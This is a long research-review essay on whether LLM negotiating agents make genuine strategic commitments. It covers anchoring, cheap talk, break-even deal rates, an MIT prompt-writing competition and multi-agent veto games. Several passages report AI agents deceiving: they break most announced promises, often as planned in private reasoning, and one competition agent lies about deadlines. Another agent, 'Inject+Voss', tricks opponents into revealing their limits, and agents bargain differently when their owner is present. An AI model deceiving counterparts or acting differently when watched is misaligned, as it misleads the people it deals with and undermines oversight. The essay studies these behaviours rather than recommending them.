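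*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It reports 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Even the newest of these were about a generation behind the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026. In one version of each game, an agent read its owner's preferences in the prompt. In the other, a second model played the owner, and the agent could consult it and needed its approval for the deal.

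Agents that could talk to an owner opened more aggressively, by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but they opened more modestly in a game about dividing books, hats and balls. When two agents split $100, the side with an owner got 26% more than it did without one. Across all seven games the gain was 13.7%, but Claude Sonnet 5's gain was too small to rule out chance.

The gain depended on what the owner said. Agents whose owners only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, and those whose owners gave advice at the start and then kept quiet got about half of the full gain. In the other experiments, agents received written instructions and no further contact, so the results may understate how hard an agent bargains when its owner stays in touch.

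## Is that firmness a strategic commitment?

A model may keep refusing 55 cents as a tactic to make B give in, or it may just be following its prompt. The difference matters to B because a strategic opponent will lower its demand if B has a good outside offer, while one that is following its prompt will let B walk away. Firmness is a strategic commitment only if the agent adopts it to influence the other side, as Schelling's buyer did with his bet.

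### What a strategic bargainer should do

If A locks its demand at 60 cents, it gains 10 cents over an even split when B can see the lock, but may only lose the deal when B can't. A strategic agent should therefore be firmer when B can see that it is firm. It may still bluff when B can't, as flexible agents do in the waiting contest, but it should keep the option of giving in.

A should also respond to B's commitments. If B has visibly locked in a demand for 60 cents, A should take 40. If B has bound itself to accept 40, A should ask for 60. An agent that asks for 60 in both cases is firm, but it isn't responding to B's commitments.

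A should take account of delay and outside options before it commits, because it can't change a locked demand. If B has an offer elsewhere worth 45 cents, a locked demand for 60 drives B away, whereas a demand for 54 gets a deal. A should also ask for less if it loses more from delay, as in Abreu and Gul's model.

Finally, A should stick to its announced limit when abandoning it would earn more. Suppose A has announced that it will refuse anything below 60 cents, and B's final offer is 50. Accepting would earn A 50 cents more than refusing, but if A accepts such offers, B can safely ignore the announcement. HARD, the one-line program that always demands 60, passes this test but fails the other three, so passing this test alone does not show that an agent is strategic.

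### Three simpler explanations

A language model could keep asking for 60 cents without any view of how B will respond. It could be following an instruction. It could be anchoring, which means that a number in the prompt or an early offer pulls its later offers towards it. Or it could be continuing the pattern of its own earlier messages, since a language model produces text by extending the text it already has. Each explanation predicts that a different change will soften the agent or shift its demand:

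| Explanation | Change that should matter |
|---|---|
| Strategic commitment | Hide A's commitment from B |
| Following instructions | Remove the instruction |
| Anchoring | Replace the number |
| Repeating earlier text | Delete A's earlier messages |

Several of these may operate at once. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, for example, the target price in the prompts was both an instruction and a number.

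### Does an audience make agents firmer?

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four repeated games, each with two possible actions. In half of the pairings, each agent sent the other a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

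Announcing a plan to an audience seemed to make the agents firmer, but the messages also added text to each prompt. To separate the two effects, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions with different text in place of the message. For Qwen 2.5, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon 3, unrelated text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did (4.8 points against 4.4). Rereading their own public messages, the closest thing here to remembering a commitment, reduced switching by only 4.7 points for Qwen and had almost no effect on Gemma 2 or Granite 3.3.

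The agents also became steadier mainly in cooperating, which is different from holding out for more. Simple repetition doesn't explain their behaviour either, since without messages Qwen switched actions 94% of the time. These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones haggling over a price may behave differently. Messages changed both what the partner could see and what the agent had in its prompt, so the effect of visibility alone is still unknown.

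### How agents answer a commitment

There is better evidence that models react to the other side's commitments. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each with the structure of a simple game. Of these, 379 are games of chicken, in which a crash is the worst outcome for both sides.

In one version, each agent read that the other had signed a binding legal agreement to swerve, with independent monitoring and heavy penalties. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38%. Going straight is the selfish best reply to an opponent that must swerve, just as demanding 60 cents is A's best reply to a B that must accept 40. But both agents had received the same assurance and nothing enforced it, so they crashed when both went straight.

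Crashes also rose, to 26%, when the other side had only sent a message saying it would swerve. Such a message can be credible in chicken even though nothing enforces it, because if the sender expects the reader to believe it and go straight, the sender's best move is to swerve.

These agents took advantage of a commitment to yield. For hard-coded negotiators, it matters more whether the agents would give way to a commitment to insist, but Cobben and colleagues did not tell any agent that its opponent was bound to go straight.

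Cobben and colleagues included 141 games in which two agents want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, like two companies that need a common technical standard. Copies of the same model matched in only 47% of these games on average, about as often as two coin flips would. Claude Opus 4.5 matched in 68% and GPT-5 Nano in 23%. Pairs of different models matched about 6 percentage points more often than copies, which Cobben and colleagues attribute to copies insisting on their own preferences in the same way. This insistence was not a strategic commitment, because the agents chose without communicating and so neither could have influenced the other by standing firm.

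A similar problem affects agents that punish. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 permanently stopped cooperating after a single bad round. That policy could deter an opponent that knew about it beforehand, but not one that discovers it only by triggering it.

Models can also respond to commitments written as code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the opponent's program, writes a reply, and revises it using the payoffs it earns and automatic error checks. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), who tested models in games with fully visible source code, with first showing that a language model can interpret another agent's program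 well enough to do this.

HARD would do well against such a model. If the model is shown a program that always demands 60 cents, it should write one that asks for 40, and HARD's owner would have no reason to change HARD. However, Lin and colleagues' procedure tells the model to look for the best reply, so their results show that models can respond to visible code, but they don't show that a negotiating agent will do so unprompted.

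### Deadlines, alternatives and the first price

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, found that a known deadline made agents more likely to attack. Two agents decided in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. When the agents did not know how many periods there would be, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack. When they knew there would be exactly ten, all 80 did.

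In their private explanations, the agents often reasoned backwards from the last period, when restraint no longer earns any future benefit. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies attacking at once, yet the games with a known end had 1.7 peaceful periods on average. The agents therefore took the deadline into account without following the theory exactly. However, a deadline is different from a cost of delay or an outside option.

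The bargaining experiments come closer to testing whether firmness is strategic, but their results are weaker. Liang and Xu's agents responded to stated patience much less than theory predicts, and in the house sale, GPT-4o-mini ignored differences in time and alternatives.

An agent that chooses its demand strategically also has to work out how much the other side will concede. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both buyer and seller in a car sale with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private priorities. In some negotiations, one side also received a ranked list of the other side's top priorities.

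The informed agents understood this list and, in their reasoning, usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, but they rarely benefited from it. When only the seller had the list, its average payoff fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 1 is its ideal deal, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. The seller tended to concede more of what the buyer wanted without getting anything valuable in return.

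In 123 sedan sales, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. Anchoring is a more likely explanation than strategy. Strategic agents that cared a lot about price would open differently from those that cared little, and their final prices would differ more as a result. The link to the first price alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a strategic opening demand should also affect the final deal.

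Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to demand something in return for each concession they planned. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20% and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could write a sensible exchange for one turn but could not build a sequence of them.

### Promises that pay to break

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced an action, then let them choose privately. Averaged over all models and six games, they broke 56.6% of these promises. The rate was 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 67% for GPT-5-mini, 64% for GPT-5, 59% for Llama 3.3 70B, 57% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, 56% for GPT-5-nano, 54% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 29% for Qwen3-30B.

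The researchers chose those announcements, so one might object that the models never promised anything. In *When Agents Lie*, five copies of a model made their own announcements after planning privately, and played for ten rounds. This table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in groups of five:

| Game | Assigned promises, average of nine models | Own promises, GPT-5.2 | Own promises, Claude Opus 4.6 | Own promises, Llama 4 Maverick |
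|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (splitting a restaurant bill) | 52% | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar (avoiding a crowded bar) | 67% | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (fishing in a shared lake) | 69% | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (one must bear a cost for all) | 41% | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods (paying into a common pool) | 54% | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link (reward depends on the lowest effort) | 60% | 15% | 0% | 25% |

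No model is consistently honest or dishonest, and the rates alone don't show whether a promise constrained what a model did. To tell, we need to know which promises the models broke. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split the bill equally. Choosing the expensive dish over the cheap one adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's own share, so the diner always gains $3.80 by ordering it.

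When GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were assigned promises, they broke every promise to order the cheap dish and kept every promise to order the expensive one. They would have ordered the same meals without promising anything. Schelling's buyer would have had to pay $5,000 for breaking his word, which made his limit believable. The models lost nothing by breaking their promises, so a counterpart had no reason to believe them.

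The good records of promise-keeping are less impressive than they look. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in Weakest Link, but all the agents had promised full effort, and any agent that did less while the others kept their word would have earned less. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all its promises in the first round and only 6% in the second. The rate fell because Claude stopped promising to order the cheap dish; its payoffs show that it still ordered the expensive one almost every time.

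Llama 4 Maverick failed in the opposite direction, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left it worse off. This also broke its promise, but it is hard to call that a selfish strategy.

Llama's agents in the fishing game came closest to keeping a promise against their own interest. They caught about two fish each, and the lake could sustain a total catch of 15, so any one of them could have taken five without harming it. They still kept 90% of their announcements. They may have treated their announcements as commitments, missed the better move, or copied the announced number from the final prompt.

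Copying is also a plausible explanation for Qwen3-30B's behavior. It kept every assigned promise in the Public Goods game, where contributing less than promised always brings a higher payoff, and nearly every one in Weakest Link. In both games, the promise was a number in the prompt that the model could repeat.

When agents broke promises they had chosen themselves, they had often planned to. In the combinations of model and game with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, at 4.5%. The prompt had agents state their intended action and their announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. When most models broke a promise assigned to them, their reasoning usually showed no sign that they had noticed.

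Models also differ in how they treat other agents' promises. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent playing with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. When the others promised to order the cheap dish, Llama ordered it, but they then ordered the expensive one. When Llama announced last, after reading everyone else's promises, its earnings fell to 0.23. The result depends on the mix of agents, since two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned more than the GPT-5.2 agents did. Still, an agent that believes such promises would give 60 cents to anyone who said that demand was final.

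### The model or its owner?

A model can fail all these tests while its owner passes them. Suppose A's owner knows that B can read A's prompt and has no other offer, and so writes "Never accept less than 60 cents". The owner has chosen that demand for its effect on B, and the model only has to follow it, like Schelling's agent whose board would not meet again for months.

The owner may prefer a model with no strategy of its own, because a model that reasons about consequences may accept 50 cents during the talks on the grounds that it is better than nothing. Following instructions is a reason to doubt that the model is strategic, but it also lets the owner commit to a position. Current models don't always follow their instructions. GPT-4.1, for example, sometimes sold to o3 at a loss.

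Not every owner who writes such a prompt is making a strategic commitment. Some will set a minimum price to save time, as eBay sellers do, and would have chosen the same price whether or not buyers could see it. Others will choose the minimum carefully but keep the power to change it during the talks. Even a perfectly obedient model then gives B no assurance that the minimum will hold, because the owner can still change it.

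Firmness that comes from training may not be anyone's commitment. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a model bargain harder by rewarding it for profit, and a developer can do the same without knowing which opponents the model will meet or what they will be able to see. If the developer published evidence of that firmness to win concessions for its customers, the developer would be the one acting strategically.

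### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would let A write its own instructions before the talks, including a minimum share that software then enforces. In half the runs, A would learn that B can read these instructions, and in the other half that B cannot. The model, the stakes and the rest of the prompt would stay the same, and B would have no outside option.

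If A is strategic, it should choose a higher minimum when B can read it. The other explanations predict no difference, because both versions contain the same instructions and numbers and there are no earlier messages to repeat. Since A chooses before B does anything, B's reactions can't affect the result.

A second version would test behaviour during the talks. A's owner would write, "Ask for 60 cents, but settle for less if you have to," and B would follow a script that offers 50 cents in every round. If B can read that sentence, it knows A is bluffing, so the prediction reverses and a strategic A should give in sooner than it would if the sentence were secret. An agent that merely acts tougher in front of an audience would hold out longer when B can read its instructions, in both versions of the experiment.

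Lorè and colleagues found that unrelated text changed how steadily their models played, so a third group should receive an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A fourth could be told that an auditor, but not B, will read the instructions, to test whether being watched matters in itself. The wording also has to stay fixed. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their stories, models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken were 10.6 percentage points less likely to choose the outcome that was best for both sides combined.

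The experiment would be cheap to run. If A accepted 50 cents in 40% of negotiations when B could read the instructions and 30% when it couldn't, about 360 negotiations per version would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If visibility made no difference, they could test the other explanations by removing the instruction, changing the 60 to 70, or deleting A's earlier messages. They could then repeat the test with people who write prompts for their agents, telling only half of them that the other side will read the prompts. If the people who were told set higher minimums, but models choosing their own minimums did not, the strategic commitment would come from the owners rather than the models.

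## When does appearing immovable earn more than it loses in failed deals?

A firm agent loses its owner some deals, whatever makes it firm. An agent that insists on 60 cents of a dollar earns more than an even split from every counterpart that gives in, and nothing from those that would have taken 50 cents but refuse 40. Whether it earns more overall than it would by splitting evenly depends on how many counterparts there are of each kind.

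### The break-even deal rate

Suppose A's present agent reaches a deal with probability q and gets a share s each time. If the talks fail, A collects its outside option, d. Its average payoff is

qs + (1 − q)d = d + q(s − d).

A firmer agent gets a larger share α but reaches a deal with a lower probability, q′. Firmness therefore pays only if

q′(α − d) > q(s − d).

For example, say the present agent splits the dollar evenly and closes 90% of its negotiations. If A has no outside option, that is worth 45 cents on average, and an agent that demands 60 cents earns more as long as it closes over 75%. If A could get 20 cents elsewhere, a failed deal costs it less, and the deal rate may fall to 67.5%. The break-even rates for other demands are:

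| Demand | No outside option | Outside option of 20 cents | Outside option of 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 75% | 67.5% | 45% |
| 70 cents | 64% | 54% | 30% |
| 80 cents | 56% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 90 cents | 50% | 39% | 18% |

A large demand can earn more overall even if many deals fail, but larger demands usually cause more failures. The last column probably overstates the benefit of firmness, because an agent that can get 40 cents elsewhere might get more than half the dollar without being firm.

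For a given demand and outside option, only the proportion of its usual deals that A loses matters. If A demands 60 cents and has no outside option, it can lose up to one in six of the deals it used to close without earning less overall, whether it used to close 90% of its negotiations or 50%. With an outside option of 20 cents, it can lose up to one in four. This helps owners, who seldom know how many of their failed negotiations were hopeless from the start.

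Delay raises the deal rate that firmness needs to break even. If firmness delays every deal by a day, 60 cents is worth only 54 at a discount rate of 0.1 per day, and the deal rate has to stay above 83% instead of 75%.

The rule also leaves out the other side's losses. At a deal rate of exactly 75%, A's owner is as well off as before, but B's average payoff falls from 45 cents to 30.

### What tournaments have measured

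To apply the rule, an owner needs to know how far the deal rate falls. Tournaments between negotiating programs are an obvious place to look. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began in 2010 and now has leagues for programs that bargain with each other, with people, or for factory managers in a supply chain. Traditional entrants choose among deals with defined payoffs, so tone and argument matter little.

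Language models made such tactics testable. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) describes a platform called NegotiationArena and reports that looking weak helped a model, as it had helped Schelling's buyer. By pretending to be desperate, the model could raise its payoff by 20% against GPT-4.

The MIT competition provides much more data. Vaccaro and colleagues ran every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in the prompts participants had written. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

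GPT-4.5 then scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, while dominance meant assertiveness, such as opening with an ambitious price or using an outside option. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with the model, with intraclass correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance.

The estimates below compare a prompt that scored 100 on a trait with one that scored 0, holding the other trait fixed. Furniture payoffs are dollars gained over the outside option, and a dash marks an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

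| | Table | Chair | Employment contract | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deal rate | 75% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Effect of warmth, given a deal | −$12 | – | −66 points | −179 points |
| Effect of warmth, all negotiations | +$12 | +$6 | +223 points | +452 points |
| Effect of dominance, given a deal | – | +$8 | +56 points | – |
| Effect of dominance, all negotiations | – | +$6 | – | – |

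Warm agents reached more deals in all four exercises. In three of them they also settled for less, but the extra deals were worth more than the concessions. The break-even rule applies here in reverse, since a warm agent accepts a smaller share to keep its deal rate up.

Dominance had no detectable effect on an agent's own deal rate in any exercise. In the chair sale, a store would pay the seller $40 or sell the buyer a similar chair for $120, so the two had $80 to divide. The $8 gain from dominance was therefore 10% of the total, equivalent to moving from an even split to a 60% share. This is the competition's best evidence for bargaining hard, but the gain did not appear in the table sale, and dominance made no clear difference to the overall payoff in the two contracts.

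Dominance also had drawbacks. Conversations were about four messages longer at the highest dominance score than at the lowest. In the chair sale, facing a highly dominant counterpart cost an agent about $5 per negotiation, so most of what one owner gained came from the other. When Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's scores to their analysis of the table sale, they found that agents reached fewer deals with dominant counterparts, but an agent's own dominance still made no difference. These two results are hard to reconcile unless dominance has different effects in buyers and sellers.

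Individual agents differed far more than these averages suggest. In the chair sale, deal rates ranged from 40% to 86%, and the average payoff was $27.64. To match that average, an agent that closed 40% of its negotiations had to gain $69 per deal, or 86% of the available $80, while one that closed 86% needed only $32. The most successful agent averaged $49 over all its chair negotiations, so it gained at least $57 per deal. Unless it regularly took more than the whole $80, it also closed at least 61% of them. An agent can therefore win a large share and still close deals at a respectable rate, though most prompts did not achieve both.

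Participants did not seem to learn this from their first results. The 157 who entered both rounds wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant in the second round.

### The agent that others walked away from

The best-known failure was an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt recommended extreme demands, ultimatums and lies about deadlines. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value.

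One transcript shows how this happened. The agent opened by asking $150 for the chair. The buyer offered $125, which was $5 more than the store's price, but the agent refused and came down only to $140. The buyer then went back to $120. The agent replied that it would take $140 or keep the chair, and the buyer left for the store. The agent gained nothing, when accepting $125 could have gained it $85 over its outside option, more than the whole amount the two had to divide.

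"Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, also opened at $150 in one of its chair sales. It asked the buyer about the living room, lowered its price in small steps and sold the chair for $126 with a cushion included. This buyer, too, was willing to pay more than the store charged. The two conversations are hand-picked, but they suggest that opening at an extreme price did less damage than refusing to lower it.

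The overall winner, NegoMate, combined a fixed limit with some freedom above it. Its prompt had it work out a lowest acceptable price and a plan for concessions before it bargained. In one chair sale, it decided to go no lower than $100, asked for $120 and then $110, and sold at $100. That gave it $60 of the $80 available.

### Why dominance is not commitment

Every agent faced the same opponents, so the differences between agents cannot be due to some having easier opponents. But participants chose their own prompts, and warm prompts may differ from cold ones in many other ways. For example, the people who wrote them may have had more negotiating experience or given clearer instructions. To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers would have to add and remove friendly sentences in otherwise identical prompts. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 0.2% of the variation in payoffs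 from individual chair negotiations.

The setting also limits what the results can show. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the agents had no memory of earlier opponents. The judges gave credit for speed and for leaving a good impression, so some participants may have given up money on purpose.

The bigger problem for hard-coded agents is that the dominance score does not measure whether an agent will concede. Therapist 2.0 scored 85 and conceded $24. The Art of the Deal scored 100 and conceded $10, and its prompt quoted Donald Trump's admission that he sometimes settles for less than he sought. An agent called "Loser" behaved most like the theory's inflexible type. Its entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", and it scored 0 for both traits. As a seller, it asked for $200 in every message until the buyer gave up.

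None of these agents could prove a limit to the other side, so a buyer who heard "I'll take $140 or I'll keep it" could not tell whether that was true. The competition therefore tests assertive language and does not show how agents would respond to a commitment they could verify.

A variant of the chair sale could measure this directly. Software would stop the seller from accepting less than $88, the price that gives it 60% of the $80 surplus, and the buyer would see proof of this limit in half of the runs. If the locked seller closed more than 57% of its sales, it would earn more than a seller that split the surplus evenly and closed 68%, the average deal rate.

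"Inject+Voss", the agent that tricked its opponents into revealing their final offers, shows how useful it is to know the other side's limit. It came second for value claimed. In one chair sale it learned that the buyer would go to $120 and accepted that price at once, taking the full $80 of available value without risking an impasse. If the trick failed, it was instructed to hold out until it received the same offer five times in a row. It also ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which would matter more if the same agents had to meet again.

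### When several agents must agree

Firmness causes more deals to fail when several parties must agree. Suppose one agent rejects one acceptable deal in six, the break-even rate for a demand of 60 cents. If a second agent independently does the same, 31% of deals fail.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied a harder case in which five language-model agents, representing organisations, had 15 rounds to settle five project issues, such as budget and location. A proposal passed if four of the five accepted it. One agent's secret goal was to make the talks fail. In the main setting, two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than their minimum and to concede only on evidence that the others would offer nothing better.

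Every scenario contained at least eight packages that all four honest agents could accept, but groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents agreed in only 47% of negotiations, and groups of Grok 4.1 Fast agents in 41.5%. The hard bargainers rejected 72% and 81%, respectively, of the proposals that met their own minimum. Negotiations that ended in a deal took more than 12 rounds on average.

The saboteur made the hard bargainers' refusals much more damaging. A proposal could pass with one rejection, so once the saboteur had rejected it, any honest agent could block it. In other versions of the experiment, agents rated each other's trustworthiness after each negotiation and carried the ratings into the next. Most failures in those versions occurred because one hard bargainer, along with the saboteur, rejected a proposal that suited every honest agent. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations.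 The hard bargainer responsible had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed that its own vote was decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

Some of the prompts also explained how to use the ratings when voting. With that guidance and ratings based on criteria of their own choosing, Grok's hard bargainers became somewhat less stubborn:

| Grok 4.1 Fast | Agreement | Acceptable proposals that hard bargainers rejected | Average gain per negotiation | Average gain per deal |
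|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard bargainers, no ratings | 41.5% | 81% | 7.8 | 18.9 |
| Two hard bargainers, ratings and guidance | 53.5% | 72% | 10.0 | 18.7 |
| One hard bargainer, no ratings | 45.5% | 76% | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| One hard bargainer, ratings and guidance | 68.5% | 70% | 8.5 | 12.4 |

The gains are points above each honest agent's minimum, averaged over the honest agents. The last column, the gain per negotiation divided by the agreement rate, hardly changes within each pair of rows. By holding out, these groups lost many deals and gained almost nothing extra on the deals they still made. A hard bargainer could still have done well while leaving the other honest agents worse off, because the averages combine them.

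The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table does not show what happens when a hard bargainer leaves, because Sarker and colleagues drew new private preferences for the groups with one hard bargainer. They also had no groups without hard bargainers, and an owner would need such groups to estimate q.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the role. With the same two hard bargainers and no ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents agreed 94.5% of the time and almost never accepted less than their minimum. GPT-5.4-Mini agents agreed 95.5% of the time but broke their limits more often. An instruction to bargain hard can therefore make one model lose more than half its deals and another very few.

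### When a refusal costs only a turn

Aggressive offers did much better in a trading game described in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players each started with ten chips of every colour and valued the colours differently. They took turns proposing a total of nine swaps, and either of the other players could accept each one. The researchers recruited 216 people and then replayed their games with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with purpose-built Bayesian agents.

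A Bayesian agent keeps a list of what the other players' chips might be worth to them and updates it after every acceptance or refusal. It multiplies its own gain from each possible swap by the probability that somebody will accept, then proposes the swap with the highest result. This applies the break-even rule to a single offer, so the agent would ask for 60 cents instead of 50 only if it expected to lose fewer than one acceptance in six.

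The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. Yet their groups achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. With three chip colours, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving five chips for one, and other models readily accepted them. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips.

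These results support ambitious offers more than they support commitment. A Bayesian agent whose offer was refused lost one turn but learned something about the other players, so it could propose a better swap next time, whereas an inflexible agent would have repeated the same one. The groups were also never mixed, so each Bayesian agent bargained only with others that accepted any swap that left them better off. These were the easiest kind of counterpart, much like HARD meeting YIELD. Qian and colleagues did not test whether people would tolerate such offers. The figures also measure the group's total gain, so they are weak evidence of whether an aggressive player earns more than the others in its group.

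### When the other side can leave

People who suspect they face a stubborn program may become stubborn themselves. Subjects in the experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) copied the computer players' fixed demand, but they also made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts. An owner who relies on the model alone will therefore probably underestimate the cost of delay. Embrey and colleagues consider the model most useful where people understand why some bargainers never move, as they might if a popular negotiating product were known for its fixed minimum.

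A bargainer that cannot leave and is sure that the other side will never move can do no better than concede. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, asked what happens if it can leave. Suppose that agents A and B are splitting a dollar, that each might be an inflexible type that demands 60 cents, and that each has an outside offer worth 45 cents. Conceding would give B only 40 cents, so B never concedes, and it leaves if it becomes convinced that A is inflexible. A flexible A that imitates the inflexible type can therefore never collect the 60 cents, and B leaves sooner if the imitation is more convincing.

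The outside offers also make it safe for an agent to reveal that it is flexible. Without them, B could respond to A's admission by standing firm until A accepted 40. A would now rather take its outside offer of 45, and B knows this, so B gains nothing by standing firm. Two flexible agents can therefore admit they are flexible and split the dollar evenly without delay. An inflexible agent gets no more than its outside option.

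The alternative only has to be worth more than the firm demand leaves. Against a demand for 60 cents of a dollar, an alternative worth 45 cents is enough, and against a demand for 80 cents, 25 cents is enough. In Rubinstein's model, neither alternative would affect the outcome, because nobody believes a threat to leave for 45 or 25 cents when 50 is available.

In *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types*, Heggedal, Helland and Våge Knutsen (2022) tested this prediction by varying whether subjects had outside options and whether some players were computers with an inflexible demand. When these computers were present, outside options sharply reduced both imitation and delay, as predicted. However, the benefit depended on subjects having similar beliefs about how common obstinate players were. Outside options might therefore do less to discourage bluffing in a real market,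 where each side must guess how many agents are hard-coded.

The MIT researchers suspect that something similar applies to tone. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other is cold or disrespectful. The competition did not test this.

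### Where firmness pays

A firm demand is most likely to succeed against a counterpart with no alternative. By Compte and Jehiel's argument, a supplier with only one possible customer will eventually accept 40 cents, but a supplier with an offer of 45 cents elsewhere will not. The firm agent's own alternatives make firmness more worthwhile. In the first example, an outside option of 20 cents let A lose a quarter of its deals, instead of a sixth, before firmness stopped being worthwhile. A fallback agreement after a clash would help in the same way, at least until other owners responded with bolder demands.

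It also helps to know roughly where the other side's limit lies. Inject+Voss used a trick to find out and the Bayesian agents learned from refusals, while The Art of the Deal ignored the limit and asked for more than the buyer could sensibly pay. An owner without this information would do better with NegoMate's approach, which sets a private minimum and leaves room to concede above it, than with a single fixed price. If each refusal uses up only a turn, as in the chip game, an agent can start high and adjust, but the case for doing so weakens as delay becomes more harmful.

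Firmness is a poor choice if several parties hold a veto, as the near misses among Sarker and colleagues' agents show, or if the other side is likely to respond with firmness of its own, as Embrey and colleagues' subjects did. It also loses value as more agents adopt it, whether or not agents can see who is committed, so an owner who measured q′ last year, when few counterparts had firm agents, would need to measure it again.
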